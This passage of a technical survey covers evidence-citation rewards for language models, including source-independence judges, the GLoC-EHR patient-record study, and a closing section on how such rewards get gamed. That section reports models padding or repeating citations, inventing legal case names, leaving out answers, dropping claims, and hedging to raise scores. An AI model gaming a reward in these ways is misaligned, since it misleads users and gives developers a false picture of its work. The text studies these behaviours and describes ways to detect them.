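5. If they agree, the answer keeps to what they say. If they conflict, it states which source takes which position.
6. In a conflict, the answer weighs the sources' authority, date and consistency, or explains why the evidence can't settle the matter.

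The answer's label is the number of the step it fails, or 7 if it passes every step that applies. The reward is (label − 1) / 6. An answer that relies on copies earns 0.33, one that misses a conflict earns 0.5, and one that mentions a conflict without saying who disagrees earns 0.67.

When the sources agree, the fifth step checks for three kinds of error. An overclaim extends a finding too far, for example by recommending a drug to all patients when the sources cover only early-stage disease. An underclaim adds doubt that the sources don't justify. A framing error confuses one kind of fact with another, such as a successful clinical trial with regulatory approval.

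The researchers first examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All had passed a correctness check, so a reward based only on the answer would have given them full marks. Only 33.2% passed every step. In another 33.2%, the cited pages did not come from at least two independent origins, and a further 12.5% missed a conflict.

Only two of the answers failed at the sixth step, too few to train a judge on, so the researchers edited sets of real documents and rewrote the answers to produce each kind of failure. On a benchmark of 1,160 such examples, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled 38.3% correctly before training. After it was trained to imitate a larger model's judgements and then trained with GRPO, it labelled 83.9% correctly. GLM-5.3-Flash, a model 80 times its size, scored 86.6% without special training but wrote 6.4 times as much text per judgement.

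Zhao and colleagues then used the small judge as the only reward for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. The retrieved documents stayed fixed, so the model could improve only its answers. A different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled the Qwen model's answers to 512 questions before and after 200 training steps.

| First failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
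| 2. Only one source | 42 | 4 |
| 3. No independent sources | 123 | 172 |
| 4. Missed conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5. Misstated agreement or vague about conflict | 53 | 123 |
| 6. Poor weighing of conflict | 20 | 33 |
| None | 25 | 50 |

The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the number of answers that passed every step doubled. Much of the gain came from the model learning to cite at all. Among answers that reached the fourth step, the share that missed a conflict fell only from 39% to 35%. Among those that reached the fifth, the share that failed that step rose from 54% to 60%. These percentages give little sign that the model learned to weigh conflicting evidence, but they don't rule out improvement, because more questions, possibly harder ones, reached these steps after training.

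The experiment has no answer-only model for comparison, and it measures how answers treat their sources, not whether the answers are true. Because the steps are scored in order, an answer that cites one authoritative source and handles a disagreement well can fail at the second step and get no credit for later ones. If all the supporting documents share one origin, no honest answer can get past the third step, and the model can score higher only if the judge mistakes copies for independent sources.

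### Leaving the weighing to a fixed rule

Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes that a fixed formula, rather than the model, should weigh the evidence. The model reads each source separately and reports what the source suggests, how reliable that reading is, the reason, and where it came from. The formula then combines the reports.

Sources that don't support a conclusion may be evidence against it, so the formula can't just count the sources that do. Suppose a conclusion has a 20% chance of being true at the start, and a source supports it 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The conclusion's probability is then 39% if two of three sources support it, but about 0.1% if two of six do. This applies only when every source would have addressed the question, so a document that the search never returned doesn't count against the conclusion.

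Wu's formula adds the logarithm of each source's likelihood ratio. This ratio is how often such a source makes this report when the conclusion is true, divided by how often it does so when the conclusion is false. If n sources share an origin, the formula divides their combined contribution by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where ρ is the correlation between them. Three agreeing reports from such sources count as 1.875 independent ones at a correlation of 0.3 and as 1.364 at 0.6. The exact values in Shao and colleagues' cases are 1.702 and 1.274, so the formula's discount is slightly too small in those cases, but it is far more accurate than no discount.

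There is little evidence for the approach as a whole. Wu tested separate reading on the task of identifying why 33 past business deals turned out as they did.

| Method | Precision | Coverage | F1 per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources in one prompt | 0.645 | 0.607 | 0.614 |
| Each source separately, with earlier ones as context | 0.824 | 0.459 | 0.587 |
| The same, with the most common reason as a fallback | 0.772 | 0.554 | 0.614 |

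Here precision and coverage are measures of the reasons identified, not of passages. Separate reading produced fewer false reasons but missed more true ones, though there were too few deals for any of these differences to be reliable. The system combined its readings by a vote with hand-set weights, so the test is not evidence for or against the proposed formula. The test also left out every deal whose outcome had no identifiable reason, and those are the cases where a system should decline to answer.

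If a fixed formula combined the model's readings of the sources, a reward would only have to train the model to read each source well. Copies could not inflate the final probability, provided that someone had identified their shared origin and estimated the correlation. But some evidence makes sense only in combination. In the earlier search for the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV, a page about the location of Cabo Verde is useless to a model that hasn't seen the page linking the code to the country. Wu's system reduces this problem by showing the model earlier sources as it reads each new one. However, the readings then influence one another, so adding their likelihood ratios is no longer exact.

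## A worked example: citing findings from patient records

In *GLoC-EHR*, Shin and Kim (2026) train a language model to predict what will happen to hospital patients and to list the findings behind each prediction. They also describe the earlier versions of their evidence reward and what went wrong with each, so we can follow its development from first draft to final test.

### The task

The model answers one of three yes-or-no questions about a patient: whether they will die in hospital, stay more than seven days, or return within 30 days of discharge. It receives records from the first 24 hours of the admission for the first two questions, and from the whole admission for the third. In the test data, about 3% of patients died, 37% had a long stay and 7% returned. The records come from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified hospital records, and each one is a sequence of coded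 events such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. Half of the 24-hour records have fewer than 100 events, but one in ten has more than 600.

Each response has a bulleted list of relevant findings, then some reasoning, then the answer. Earlier work on patient records mostly did not check such findings. Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded only correct answers, which raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on medical calculations from 9.7% to 41.3%. The reward in *EHR-R1* (2025) also requires a stage in which the model extracts information from the record, but a model could invent findings in that stage and still meet the requirement.

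Invented findings are a particular risk for GLoC-EHR because its language model has to name findings from vectors and can't copy them from text. A separate encoder turns each event in the record into a vector, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters receives the vectors through a global memory and a local memory. The global memory compresses the whole record into 64 vectors. The local memory holds the vectors of up to 64 single events, which a selector chooses without using the question.

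Before reinforcement learning, Shin and Kim trained the model to imitate about 2,500 responses from a much larger model that was given both the record and the outcome. After this training, 58% of the findings the model listed matched nothing in the patient's record. Shin and Kim then trained it with GRPO, sampling four rollouts per question.

### Matching a finding to the record

A program compares each listed finding with every event in the model's input, including events outside the local memory. It applies four rules.

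1. If the finding gives a direction, such as "low" or "very high", the event must have the same one.
2. Both must agree on negation ("no evidence of") and on whether the condition belongs to the patient or to a relative.
3. The program calculates how far the wording overlaps, giving rare words more weight:

overlap = 2 × weight of shared words / (weight of words in the finding + weight of words in the event)

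4. It accepts the match if either text contains all the content words of the other. Otherwise, the overlap must be at least 0.55, and every rare word in the finding must also occur in the event. A word is rare if it appears in no more than 2% of the 20,561 descriptions in the model's medical vocabulary.

The condition on rare words prevents some dangerous confusions. "Acute on chronic renal failure" and "acute on chronic heart failure" share three of their four content words. If every word had the same weight, the overlap would be 0.75, enough to pass. The program rejects the match because "renal" is missing from the second phrase.

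Shin and Kim report two remaining errors. The program rejects "kidney failure" when the record says "renal failure", because it compares words and not meanings. It also gives the bare word "sodium" the same credit as the full finding of low sodium. A model that isn't sure whether the sodium was high or low therefore has an incentive to leave the direction out, because stating it could lose credit and omitting it loses none.

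The model can tag a finding as a risk factor, a protective factor or counterevidence, but the program strips the tag before scoring. Calling a protective finding a risk factor therefore doesn't lower the score, though a doctor would care about the difference.

### The drafts that failed

The first draft gave credit for every supported item in the list, including repeats. If a model lists one supported finding and three unsupported ones, a quarter of the list has support. Repeating the supported finding six more times raises that share to seven tenths but tells the reader nothing new. In Shin and Kim's run, rollouts with ten or more duplicated items had an average total reward of 0.63, compared with 0.15 for rollouts with fewer than three.

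Repetition probably doesn't explain that whole gap. At the weight Shin and Kim finally chose, the evidence score can change the total by at most 0.30, so if the draft used the same weight, the repetitive rollouts must also have done better on something else, such as the answer. There is still an incentive to repeat citations, and the fix is to give credit only for the first citation of a finding.

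Shin and Kim's matcher is a fixed rule, yet the model could raise its score by repeating itself. Lin and colleagues call rule-based rewards "immune to reward hacking", but they were writing about rules that compare a final answer with a known one.

The next problem was that the lists became too short. In a second run, the score was the total credit divided by the number of items in the list. Over 1,880 training steps, the average list shrank from 10.96 items to 5.63, while the score rose from 0.18 to 0.38. Much of the shortening was welcome because the model was leaving out unsupported findings. But after about 1,100 steps it also began to leave out supported ones, and the number of distinct supported findings fell from 3.09 to 2.64. Similarly, in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model rewarded for factual accuracy avoided errors by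 giving very brief answers. To keep the lists from getting too short, Shin and Kim divided the total credit by at least four, even when a list had fewer items.

They dropped a third idea after checking it against saved rollouts. They wanted the list to be informative about the outcome, so they removed the reasoning, hid the record, and had the model answer from its list alone. The reward would have been 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct answer. Within groups of rollouts for the same question, each additional item lowered this reward by 0.024 when the correct answer was "no" and raised it by 0.029 when it was "yes". A longer list of medical problems may simply make a bad outcome look more likely. About 72% of the questions had the answer "no", so the average effect of one more item would have been

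0.72 × (−0.024) + 0.28 × 0.029 = −0.009

The effect is small, but it points towards shorter lists. Shin and Kim therefore turned the test into a loss, which trains the model directly to give the correct answer a higher probability when given only its own list. This mostly teaches the model to use the lists it writes. The program calculates the loss after the list is written, so the loss doesn't favour short lists over long ones or directly reward choosing more informative findings.

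### The final formula

The credit for a supported finding is one minus the share of training records that contain it. A finding that occurs in 10% of records earns 0.9, and a routine result that occurs in 70% earns 0.3. Unsupported findings, repeats, and details such as age and sex earn nothing. Age needs its own exclusion because any particular age is rare, so it would otherwise earn almost full credit. The score is then

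score = total credit / (number of items listed, or 4 if fewer)

| Credits of the listed items | Plain average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first two rows show why the minimum helps. Under a plain average, the model gains by dropping its third finding, because 0.7 is below the average of the three. With the minimum of four, the same omission lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.425. The third row adds an unsupported fourth finding and the score doesn't change, so a model with three findings can add one guess without lowering its score.

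Above four items, the old incentive to drop true findings returns. In the last two rows, dropping a true finding with a credit of 0.3 raises the score from 0.70 to 0.80. Once a list has four items, another finding raises the expected score only if its credit, multiplied by the chance that it matches the record, exceeds the current score. The trained model's average score was 0.42, and at that score even a finding that is certain to match lowers the score if it occurs in more than 58% of records.

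It's unclear whether the minimum solved the problem. For lists of four or more items, the final formula is the same as a plain average. The average list in the failed run never fell below 5.6 items, so the minimum could only have affected lists that were shorter than average. Distinct findings did rise in the final run, but Shin and Kim also made other changes and didn't test the minimum separately.

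In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) have the model break its response into separate claims, and they add up the rewards for those claims instead of averaging them. Each correct claim adds 1, and every claim, right or wrong, subtracts 0.6. Including a claim therefore raises the expected reward if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being correct, whatever else the response contains. With Shin and Kim's credits and 0.2 subtracted per item, the five findings in the fourth row would earn 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5 and the four in the last row 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4, so the model would keep the weak finding. The drawback is that the total has no upper limit, so a model could list every rare event in the record. Liu and Wang use a separate check to guard against irrelevant claims.

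Shin and Kim's formula has no such check, because it credits findings for being rare rather than relevant. When the question is whether the patient will die, an unusual but harmless diagnosis earns nearly full credit and a common sign of danger earns little. The formula also doesn't measure coverage. A list of four findings scores the same as a list of twelve if their average credit is equal. There is no reference list of what the model should have cited, so the score is closer to precision, with a bonus for unusual findings and a penalty for very short lists.

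The full reward is

reward = answer + 0.15 × evidence + 0.10 × format − length penalty

The answer term is +1 or −1. The evidence term is 2 × score − 1, so it also ranges from −1 to +1, and an empty list gets −1. The format term has the same range and depends on four checks of the response's structure. The length penalty starts at 768 tokens and is at most 0.1. An invalid answer gets −1.5, which is lower than the reward for any valid response. A response that states the outcome as a fact, for example that the patient died, also gets −1.5. The model might have learned to do this from examples whose writer knew the outcome.

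A correct answer with perfect format earns 1 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.13 with the first list in the table and 1.0775 with the second. A wrong answer earns at most −0.75 and a valid correct one at least 0.65, so good evidence never makes up for a wrong prediction. But when all four rollouts give the same answer, the gap of about 0.05 between these two lists can determine which rollouts the training reinforces.

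### What the evidence terms changed

Shin and Kim trained a second version without the evidence reward or the loss for answering from the list. The table also includes the model before reinforcement learning and a version without the local memory. Prediction is the AUROC averaged over the three questions. AUROC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

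| Version | Prediction | Unsupported findings | Distinct supported findings | The same, strict matching | Prediction from the list alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.658 | 58% | 3.92 | 2.34 | 0.690 |
| Without the evidence terms | 0.867 | 58% | 3.66 | 2.21 | 0.707 |
| Full method | 0.866 | 44% | 4.15 | 2.73 | 0.755 |
| Full method, no local memory | 0.864 | 43% | 4.00 | 2.41 | 0.767 |

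Training on answers alone greatly improved the predictions but didn't change the share of unsupported findings, and the number of distinct supported findings fell slightly. The evidence terms reduced the unsupported share to 44% with no detectable change in prediction quality.

Most of that improvement came from leaving out unsupported items. The average list shrank from 10.1 items to 7.8 during the final run. Multiplying these lengths by the share of unsupported items gives roughly 5.9 unsupported items per list before the run and 3.4 after, while the number of distinct supported findings rose by only about 0.2. A doctor reading the list would have fewer false findings to discard but hardly any more true ones to consider. More than four in ten items would still have no match in the record, although some of these are true findings worded differently.

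The program that supplied the reward also produced these figures, which could make the full method look better than it is. Strict matching partly checks for this by requiring an overlap of at least 0.85 for every match, so vague entries such as "sodium" are less likely to pass. About a third of the findings that pass the ordinary rule fail the strict one. Under the strict rule, the full method's lead over the version without evidence terms grows from 13% to 24%, whereas we would expect it to shrink if the model had mainly learned to write vague findings.

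The comparison can't separate the effect of the evidence reward from that of the loss, because Shin and Kim removed both together. The last column is especially hard to interpret because only the model trained with the full method had practised answering from its own lists. The rise from 0.707 to 0.755 over the version without evidence terms may therefore reflect better reading as much as better lists. The test also counts unsupported findings, so a model that has already judged a patient to be in danger could make its list predict the outcome better by inventing an alarming result.

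A model can cite well-supported findings and still predict poorly. Llama 3.3, a larger model with 70 billion parameters and no training on the task, read the records as text and listed findings in the same format. Only 6% of its findings were unsupported, and it cited 6.33 distinct supported findings per response, far more than GLoC-EHR. But nearly all its findings repeated entries in the text it was given, and its AUROC was 0.549, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

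### Does the answer depend on the cited findings?

To find out, Shin and Kim used a removal test. They had the model write a full response, masked the vectors of the cited findings that were in its local memory, and had it write the response again. As a control, they masked the same number of uncited findings that were about equally rare. The test covered 2,062 cases. On average, the model had cited 3.2 of the roughly 44 findings in its local memory.

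| | Cited findings masked | Uncited findings masked |
|---|---|---|
| Originally cited findings that the new response still cites | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| Average change in the probability of "yes" | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Predictions that flip | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Masking the cited findings made the model 1.7 percentage points less likely to cite them again (95% interval 0.7 to 2.8), so the local memory has a small influence on what the model cites. Masking the cited findings affected the answer no more than masking other findings did. The difference in AUROC was 0.003, well within the range of chance.

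An early hint of an effect also disappeared. In the first 500 readmission cases, masking the cited findings lowered AUROC by 0.010 more than the control did, though the interval included zero. Shin and Kim fixed their main test in advance, added 1,000 cases, and found a difference of 0.002 in the other direction.

This doesn't prove that the model ignores its evidence. It still cited 86% of the findings after the masking, so it could evidently still obtain or guess them from elsewhere. The global memory summarises the whole record, and Shin and Kim left it in place. The unmasked events in the local memory may also contain traces of the masked ones, because the encoder reads each event in the context of the others. The masking may therefore have hidden only one copy of each fact, as in the first step of Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

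A stronger test would delete every mention of a finding from the record before the encoder reads it. *Context Clues* (2024) notes that repeats are common in records that span several visits, because hospitals often enter the same diagnosis each time. Even with every mention of diabetes deleted, a prescription for insulin would suggest it. The test would therefore have to delete related findings together as well as one at a time, as with the two reports on the bridge.

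Other results suggest that GLoC-EHR doesn't need the list of findings to predict well. A version trained to answer directly, with no findings or reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.873, slightly above the 0.866 of the version that cites evidence. Yu and colleagues found that written reasoning tended to matter least on tasks where answering directly worked as well. The list may likewise matter little to GLoC-EHR's predictions, although a model that can predict well without the list could still use it.

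### One training run

All the results for the evidence-citing model come from a single training run. Shin and Kim give narrow intervals, such as 13.3 to 14.0 percentage points for the reduction in unsupported findings, but these measure only the uncertainty from the choice of test patients, not how much the result would change after retraining with a different random seed.

That variation can be large. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three models with a reward for accuracy and three with a reward for faithfulness, then measured how far each model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The accuracy models scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness models +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Someone who had trained only the third model of each kind would have concluded that the accuracy reward produced more dependence, although the faithfulness models scored higher on average.

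GLoC-EHR's main result is partly protected against this because the version without the local memory was trained separately with the evidence terms. That version ended with 43% unsupported findings, close to the full method's 44% and far from the 58% without those terms. No similar check supports the smaller differences, including the 0.15 extra findings that Shin and Kim attribute to the local memory. The final run took about 55 hours on four H200 GPUs, so two more runs with the evidence terms and two more without them would take about 880 GPU hours.

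## How evidence rewards are gamed and how to detect it

Shin and Kim's early rewards led their model first to repeat findings and then to list too few. Models trained with other evidence rewards have padded their citations, invented sources, left out the answer or hedged. The reward usually rises while this happens, so a developer needs a second measurement to notice it.

### Padding, tested against an exact score

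For ordinary documents, nobody has a perfect list of the relevant evidence, so it is hard to measure how far a reward departs from the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true score. The model receives an AI agent's request, such as sending an email, along with an access policy and the policy's decision to allow or block the request. It then explains the decision in two to four sentences. The policy is an ordered list of rules about ten features of the request, including the user's role, how the user logged in, and whether the message contains passwords. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

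A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal reason if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. The scorer lists every minimal reason and calculates

precision = cited features that belong to any minimal reason / all cited features

coverage = the largest share of a single minimal reason that the response cites

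The true reward is the F1 score of the two, minus penalties for excessive length and for misstating the decision.

Suppose a policy blocks passwords sent by users who haven't logged in and personal data sent to public websites. A request that breaks both rules has two minimal reasons, each with two features. A response that cites either pair scores 1. One that cites all ten features has coverage of 1 but precision of 4/10, so it scores 0.57. The exact score therefore penalizes padding, but it doesn't require the model to mention both rules.

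Arunkumar and colleagues started with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to imitate a stronger model's explanations. It scored 0.731 on policies that it would not see in training. They then trained copies of it for 150 steps with different rewards:

- The exact reward is the score defined above.
- The sufficiency reward depends on how far the cited features settle the decision, with no penalty for extra ones.
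- The recall reward is the coverage term alone.
- The answer-only reward checks only whether the response states the right decision.
- The noisy rewards use the exact formula, but for each feature there is a 5%, 15% or 30% chance that the scorer gets wrong whether the response cited it.

The exact scorer also scored every rollout in every run. In the table, the measured reward is from the end of training, and the true reward is from 96 cases with unseen policies. The last column compares the first and last 20 training steps.

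| Reward | Measured reward | True reward | Features cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, first seed | 0.932 | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| Exact, second seed | 0.887 | 0.905 | 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Sufficiency, first seed | 1.000 | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 |
| Sufficiency, second seed | 0.988 | 0.639 | 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall | 1.000 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Answer-only | 1.000 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| 5% noise | 0.814 | 0.821 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
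| 15% noise, first seed | 0.515 | 0.678 | 5.8 → 4.3 |
| 15% noise, second seed | 0.346 | 0.648 | 3.9 → 4.5 |
| 30% noise | 0.456 | 0.641 | 5.1 → 4.5 |

The exact reward raised the true score from 0.731 to a mean of 0.871. Under the sufficiency and recall rewards, the measured score ended at or near its maximum while the true score fell below its starting point. In one late response, the model explained a blocked email by citing eight features, only three of which mattered. That response scored 1.00 under the sufficiency reward and 0.55 under the exact reward. Responses became slightly shorter during these runs, so the padding was visible in the number of cited features but not in response length.

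The answer-only reward failed for a different reason. The prompt already states the decision, so nearly every rollout got it right, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. This is an extreme case of answer-only training, since a harder question would provide more signal.

With 15% and 30% noise, the model ended below its starting score and about as low as under the sufficiency reward, although Arunkumar and colleagues describe noise as diluting the training signal. A 15% error rate per feature affects about 80% of rollouts, because each rollout has ten features. A developer would notice the poor results reported by the noisy scorers, whereas the sufficiency scorer reported near-perfect ones.

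However, the measured reward can also be high without padding. In another run, where a judge model identified the cited features, the measured reward reached 1.000 and the true score was 0.865, but the number of cited features fell from 5.3 to 4.2.

### Testing the scorer before training

A developer can find some of these faults without training a model. Arunkumar and colleagues had a program write explanations of known quality for 60 requests. The explanations were faithful, incomplete, padded, wrong about the decision, without reasons, or with only irrelevant reasons. They then measured how often each scorer preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error.

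| Scorer | Prefers the worse explanation |
|---|---|
| Answer-only | 50.4% |
| Sufficiency | 20.8% |
| Recall | 13.2% |
| 5% noise | 4.3% |
| 15% noise | 14.3% |
| 30% noise | 30.8% |

A scorer's error rate alone doesn't show what a model will do. The recall reward and the reward with 15% noise have similar error rates, but only the recall reward led to padding. Developers can also check which explanations a scorer overrates, because a model can learn to write more of those. For the Mehrikan question, they could write one response that cites the four relevant chunks, a second that adds ten irrelevant ones, and a third that cites the same chunk five times. The reward should rank the first highest.

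Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment in a second software framework, with two base models and several training set-ups. In the original runs, training with the sufficiency reward gave a true reward 0.218 points lower than training with the exact reward. In the ten repetitions, the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096 points, and it exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. The recall reward lowered true reward by 0.122 points, more than the sufficiency reward did under the same conditions. None of the explanations they tested, such as numerical precision or the number of trainable parameters, accounted for the larger gap in the original runs. The experiments therefore support the claim that these rewards encourage padding, but they can't be used to predict how much the padding will lower true reward.

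A model can also pad its citations and still get a good F1 score. On five real access policies, the model trained for sufficiency cited nearly every feature. Its coverage was 0.965 and its precision 0.702, for an average F1 of 0.779. The two models trained with the exact reward had F1 scores of 0.740 and 0.745. These differences are within the margin of error, but a developer who looked only at F1 would have no reason to suspect the padded model. The policies have only three to ten features, so citing all of them probably lowers precision only a little. Logging precision and coverage separately avoids the problem.

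The developer can fix this by including precision in the reward. This works best when most of the available passages are irrelevant. If most are relevant, the developer may also need to limit the number of citations.

### Repeating a point that has already scored

Adding precision to the reward can create a new incentive to repeat points if the scorer counts the repeats. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found this while training judge models that compare two answers, write critiques and choose the better answer. With only two options, a judge can easily choose correctly for a bad reason, so the researchers added a reward for making the same criticisms as human annotators.

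They first measured the overlap by recall. The judge learned to write too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark scores. Recall had looked like a good measure beforehand, because a recall score was the most accurate way to tell sound critiques from unsound ones on 49 hand-labelled examples, with 93.9% accuracy. But those examples came from models that had not been trained to raise that score, so the test couldn't show how easily a model could game the score.

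Wang and colleagues then switched to F1. Late in long training runs, the judge began repeating the same critique. Its responses became very long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for choosing the right answer fell. They describe both episodes without giving figures, so the size of the effects is unknown.

Repetition can inflate F1. Suppose the annotator made four points, and the judge makes one of them plus one irrelevant point. The judge's F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 4) = 0.33. If it writes the relevant point four times and the scorer counts each copy as a match, F1 becomes 2 × 4 / (5 + 4) = 0.89. The reward in the study was all or nothing, with a threshold of 0.5, so repetition would raise the judge's reward from nothing to the full amount in this example.

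The researchers addressed this by telling the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. It is more reliable to merge duplicates before calculating the score, much as Shin and Kim credited only the first citation of a finding. A program can merge identical passage numbers, but recognizing the same argument in different words requires a model.

Logging the ratio of distinct points to total points helps detect repetition. The share of repeated text is also worth logging, since PAPO's repetitive loops developed under a reward that didn't count citations.

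### Inventing sources

If a reward counts citations without checking them, an invented source earns as much as a real one. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions with the reward

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

Each quantity is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at ±3. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

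The number of citation patterns per response rose more than tenfold, from 0.056 to 0.609. In a smaller set of 84 responses, a program found 12 case names, eight of them distinct. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Some may be genuine. The program kept only one word for each party, so "Shoe v. Washington" is probably *International Shoe v. Washington*, a real decision. All 12 passed an automatic plausibility check, which for case names requires only that each party's name have at least three characters. Someone would have to look up the full names in a case database to tell which are invented.

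Released models also often invent citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 12 open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The models came from three families, with a base model and three later training stages from each. The table shows the estimated share of responses with at least one fabricated citation.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for citations |
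|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The base models mostly stopped citing when asked for sources, so their low fabrication rate doesn't show that they cite accurately. For the trained models, the rate was 28 percentage points lower when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources than when it asked for citations, so length doesn't explain the effect. The rates are approximate, because the checking process found only 78% of the fabrications in a hand-labelled sample, and 22% of the citations it flagged as fabricated were real or couldn't be verified.

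Naboulsi later added three models. The effect on trained models barely changed, but the new base model also fabricated more often when asked for citations, in 71.7% of responses, up from 47.8%.

The study can't attribute the fabrication to a reward, because it compares finished models and never changes the reward that trained them. A model that has learned to follow instructions might invent sources simply because it was told to provide some. Most of the increase had also already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate examples and earn no reward, and this counts against a simple reward explanation. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most for obscure but real sources, where the incentive to invent should be greatest, but it did not.

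The study does show that an unchecked reward would favour responses with more citations. A simple scorer based only on the number and style of citations favoured the fully trained model's response over the base model's in 85.8% of 3,600 pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, the figure was 51.6%, with nearly all pairs tied, so the preference was almost entirely for more citations. It is unknown whether the rewards that trained these models had the same bias.

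The best measurement is the share of citations that match a real source, and the fix is to reward only those citations. With a fixed set of documents, a program can check for matches using the passage numbers. *ATTRICITE* (2026) prevents citations of made-up sources by letting its model choose only from papers it has retrieved. Ma and colleagues give no citation reward if the agent answered without using a tool. These rules ensure that a source exists or that the agent searched, but not that the source supports the claim.

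### Leaving out the answer

On 320 test questions, the model trained with Sahoo and Shenk's reward mostly stopped giving an answer in the required form. This was the reward's main effect, rather than inventing sources.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a usable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among usable answers | 55.6% | 65.7% |
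| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and prove that a model that never answers can earn at least as much as one that does. This result is weaker than it sounds because the reward ignores the answer, so a long response earns the same with or without one, except for the few words the answer adds to its length. Not answering is strictly better only if responses that contain an answer are shorter or have fewer citations and legal terms.

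The length limit provides a simpler explanation. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but responses were limited to 256 tokens, which is fewer than 308 words. The prompt required the answer at the end, and responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many were probably cut off before they reached the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this cutoff effect from a learned preference for not answering. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right.

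Logging the share of usable answers would have exposed the problem early, and logging the share of responses that hit the length limit would have helped identify the cause. The simplest fixes are to ask the model for its answer first and to stop rewarding extra length at a point well below the limit. Rewarding correctness also helps if the weight is large enough. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under the original reward, while responses late in training averaged about +1.0, so a correct answer would have to add more than 2 points for the short response to match them.

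### Saying less

A model can also answer but leave out anything that might lower its reward. Suppose a response earns its reward only if every claim is supported, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported. A response with 16 claims earns the reward 44% of the time and one with eight claims earns it 66% of the time, so dropping half the claims raises the expected reward by about half.

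Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward on two models in *From Refuse to Richness*. For each question, they also wrote a checklist of what a good answer should contain and rewarded the models for covering it. "Supported" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, and "coverage" is the checklist score.

| Reward | Qwen, 4 billion: supported | Coverage | Claims | Llama, 8 billion: supported | Coverage | Claims |
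|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| Half support, half checklist | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 |

The support reward made both models include less in their answers, and the checklist reward made them include more but with less support. Training on the sum of the two rewards improved both support and coverage over the untrained models. The Llama model kept nearly all the gain in support and had almost three times the coverage it had with the support reward alone. The Qwen model lost most of the gain in support, so the best balance may differ between models.

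Rewarding the number of supported claims is a riskier fix, because irrelevant claims also count. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a detailed and accurate answer that had little to do with the question. A checklist avoids this by specifying what the answer should contain.

Counting refusals is useful, but some refusals are justified. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) counts how often a model says "I don't know" to questions it answered correctly before training. If this number rises, the model has become too cautious about those questions.

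### Hedging

A model can protect its score by hedging every claim, because hedged claims are hard to prove wrong. If a scan shows no sign of heart failure, "the scan shows heart failure" is an error, but a lenient judge may accept "the scan may be consistent with heart failure".

Suppose a correct firm claim earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a hedged one earns h. A model that has a chance p of being right should make the firm claim only if

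p − (1 − p) > h, or p > (1 + h) / 2

If the judge treats every hedge as correct, h is 1 and the model never has a reason to commit to an answer. The model should commit when it is more than 50% sure if a hedge earns 0, and when it is more than 80% sure if a hedge earns 0.6. The developer can therefore choose how sure the model must be before it commits, but only if the judge recognizes hedges as a separate category.

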